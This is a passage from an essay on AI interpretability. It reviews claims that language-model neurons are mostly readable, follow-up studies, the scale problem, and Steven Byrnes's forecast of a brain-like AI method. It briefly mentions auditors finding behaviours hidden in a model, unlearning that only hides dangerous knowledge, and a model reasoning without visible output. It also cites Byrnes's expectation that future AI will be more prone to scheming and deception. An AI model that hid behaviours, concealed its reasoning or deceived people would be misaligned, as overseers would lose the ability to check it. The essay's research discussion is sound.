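In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the old view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly wrong. The standard evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which almost no neurons in the last layer had made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He concluded that the mess had come from flaws in that particular network and from weak tools.

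He then turned to language models. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. About 90% of these signals had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model.

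Many neurons that seem to do unrelated things began by doing one thing and expanded from there. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Since "i" is never followed directly by "y" in that phrase, somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination arbitrary. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

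Other researchers have reported similar findings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

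In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in plain language. Another model, given only a description, could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron signals they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

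The main challenge so far is the number of neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to get through a single word in the largest model, even if every neuron were perfectly clear. AI agents could read them much faster, but people would then have to trust the agents' summary.

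It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the most capable models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on leading companies' secret architectures.

Readable parts would not make the whole network predictable. Every cell in the Game of Life follows a simple rule, yet people still have to run most patterns to find out what they do. If Cammarata is right, he has removed one reason for thinking that trained networks are hopelessly opaque, but he has not answered Loosemore. Readable neurons also don't provide the bounds on goals that Wilson wanted, because a neuron for "honesty" does not show that the model will act honestly in a new situation.

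Partial understanding can still be useful. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

The largest interpretability teams have moved towards such practical uses. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely. One reason was urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude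 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading its output and have more need to examine its internals.

### Byrnes expects something else

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that studying language models won't answer the question. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will discover a much more powerful method resembling the human brain's. He expects this in "probably 5–25 years" but admits that he could be wrong. He guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

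His main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units, which starts with almost no knowledge. The design must fit in a small genome. Yet without any change to that design, people have invented farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors on the savannah never needed. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so at least one powerful method remains undiscovered.

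Byrnes expects it to need very little computing power. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, and that going from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and inspectors would no longer be able to enforce a ban by monitoring the large data centres they can find today.

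The cortex is good evidence that another method exists, but much weaker evidence that it would need so little computation. Cotra estimated that a human upbringing takes 10²⁴ operations. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 300 years for that, so Byrnes has to assume, as he argues elsewhere, that the brain does far less useful computation than she supposed. The existence of a better method also doesn't show that language models will stop short of superintelligence, and he says in the essay that he won't argue that they will.

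His test at the time was whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thought language models would never manage this. Strong results in mathematics or programming do not refute him, because people set the problems and can often check the answers automatically.

Critics ask why nobody has found the better method already, given how much it would be worth. Byrnes compared the search to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a problem can stay open for a very long time and still have a fairly simple solution. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI. This fits his point that such problems can suddenly be solved, but it also strengthens an objection he had considered and rejected, that AI agents would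 find the new method themselves. He expected language models to be helpful research tools in the search, much as earlier software had been, and that now looks like an underestimate.

If Byrnes is right, the next kind of AI would resemble Kurzweil's proposal more than Yudkowsky's or Leitl's. Its builders would understand its learning rule, but it would still learn most of what it knows from experience. Byrnes also expects it to be more prone to scheming and deception than language models, so understanding the learning rule would not be enough to make it safe.
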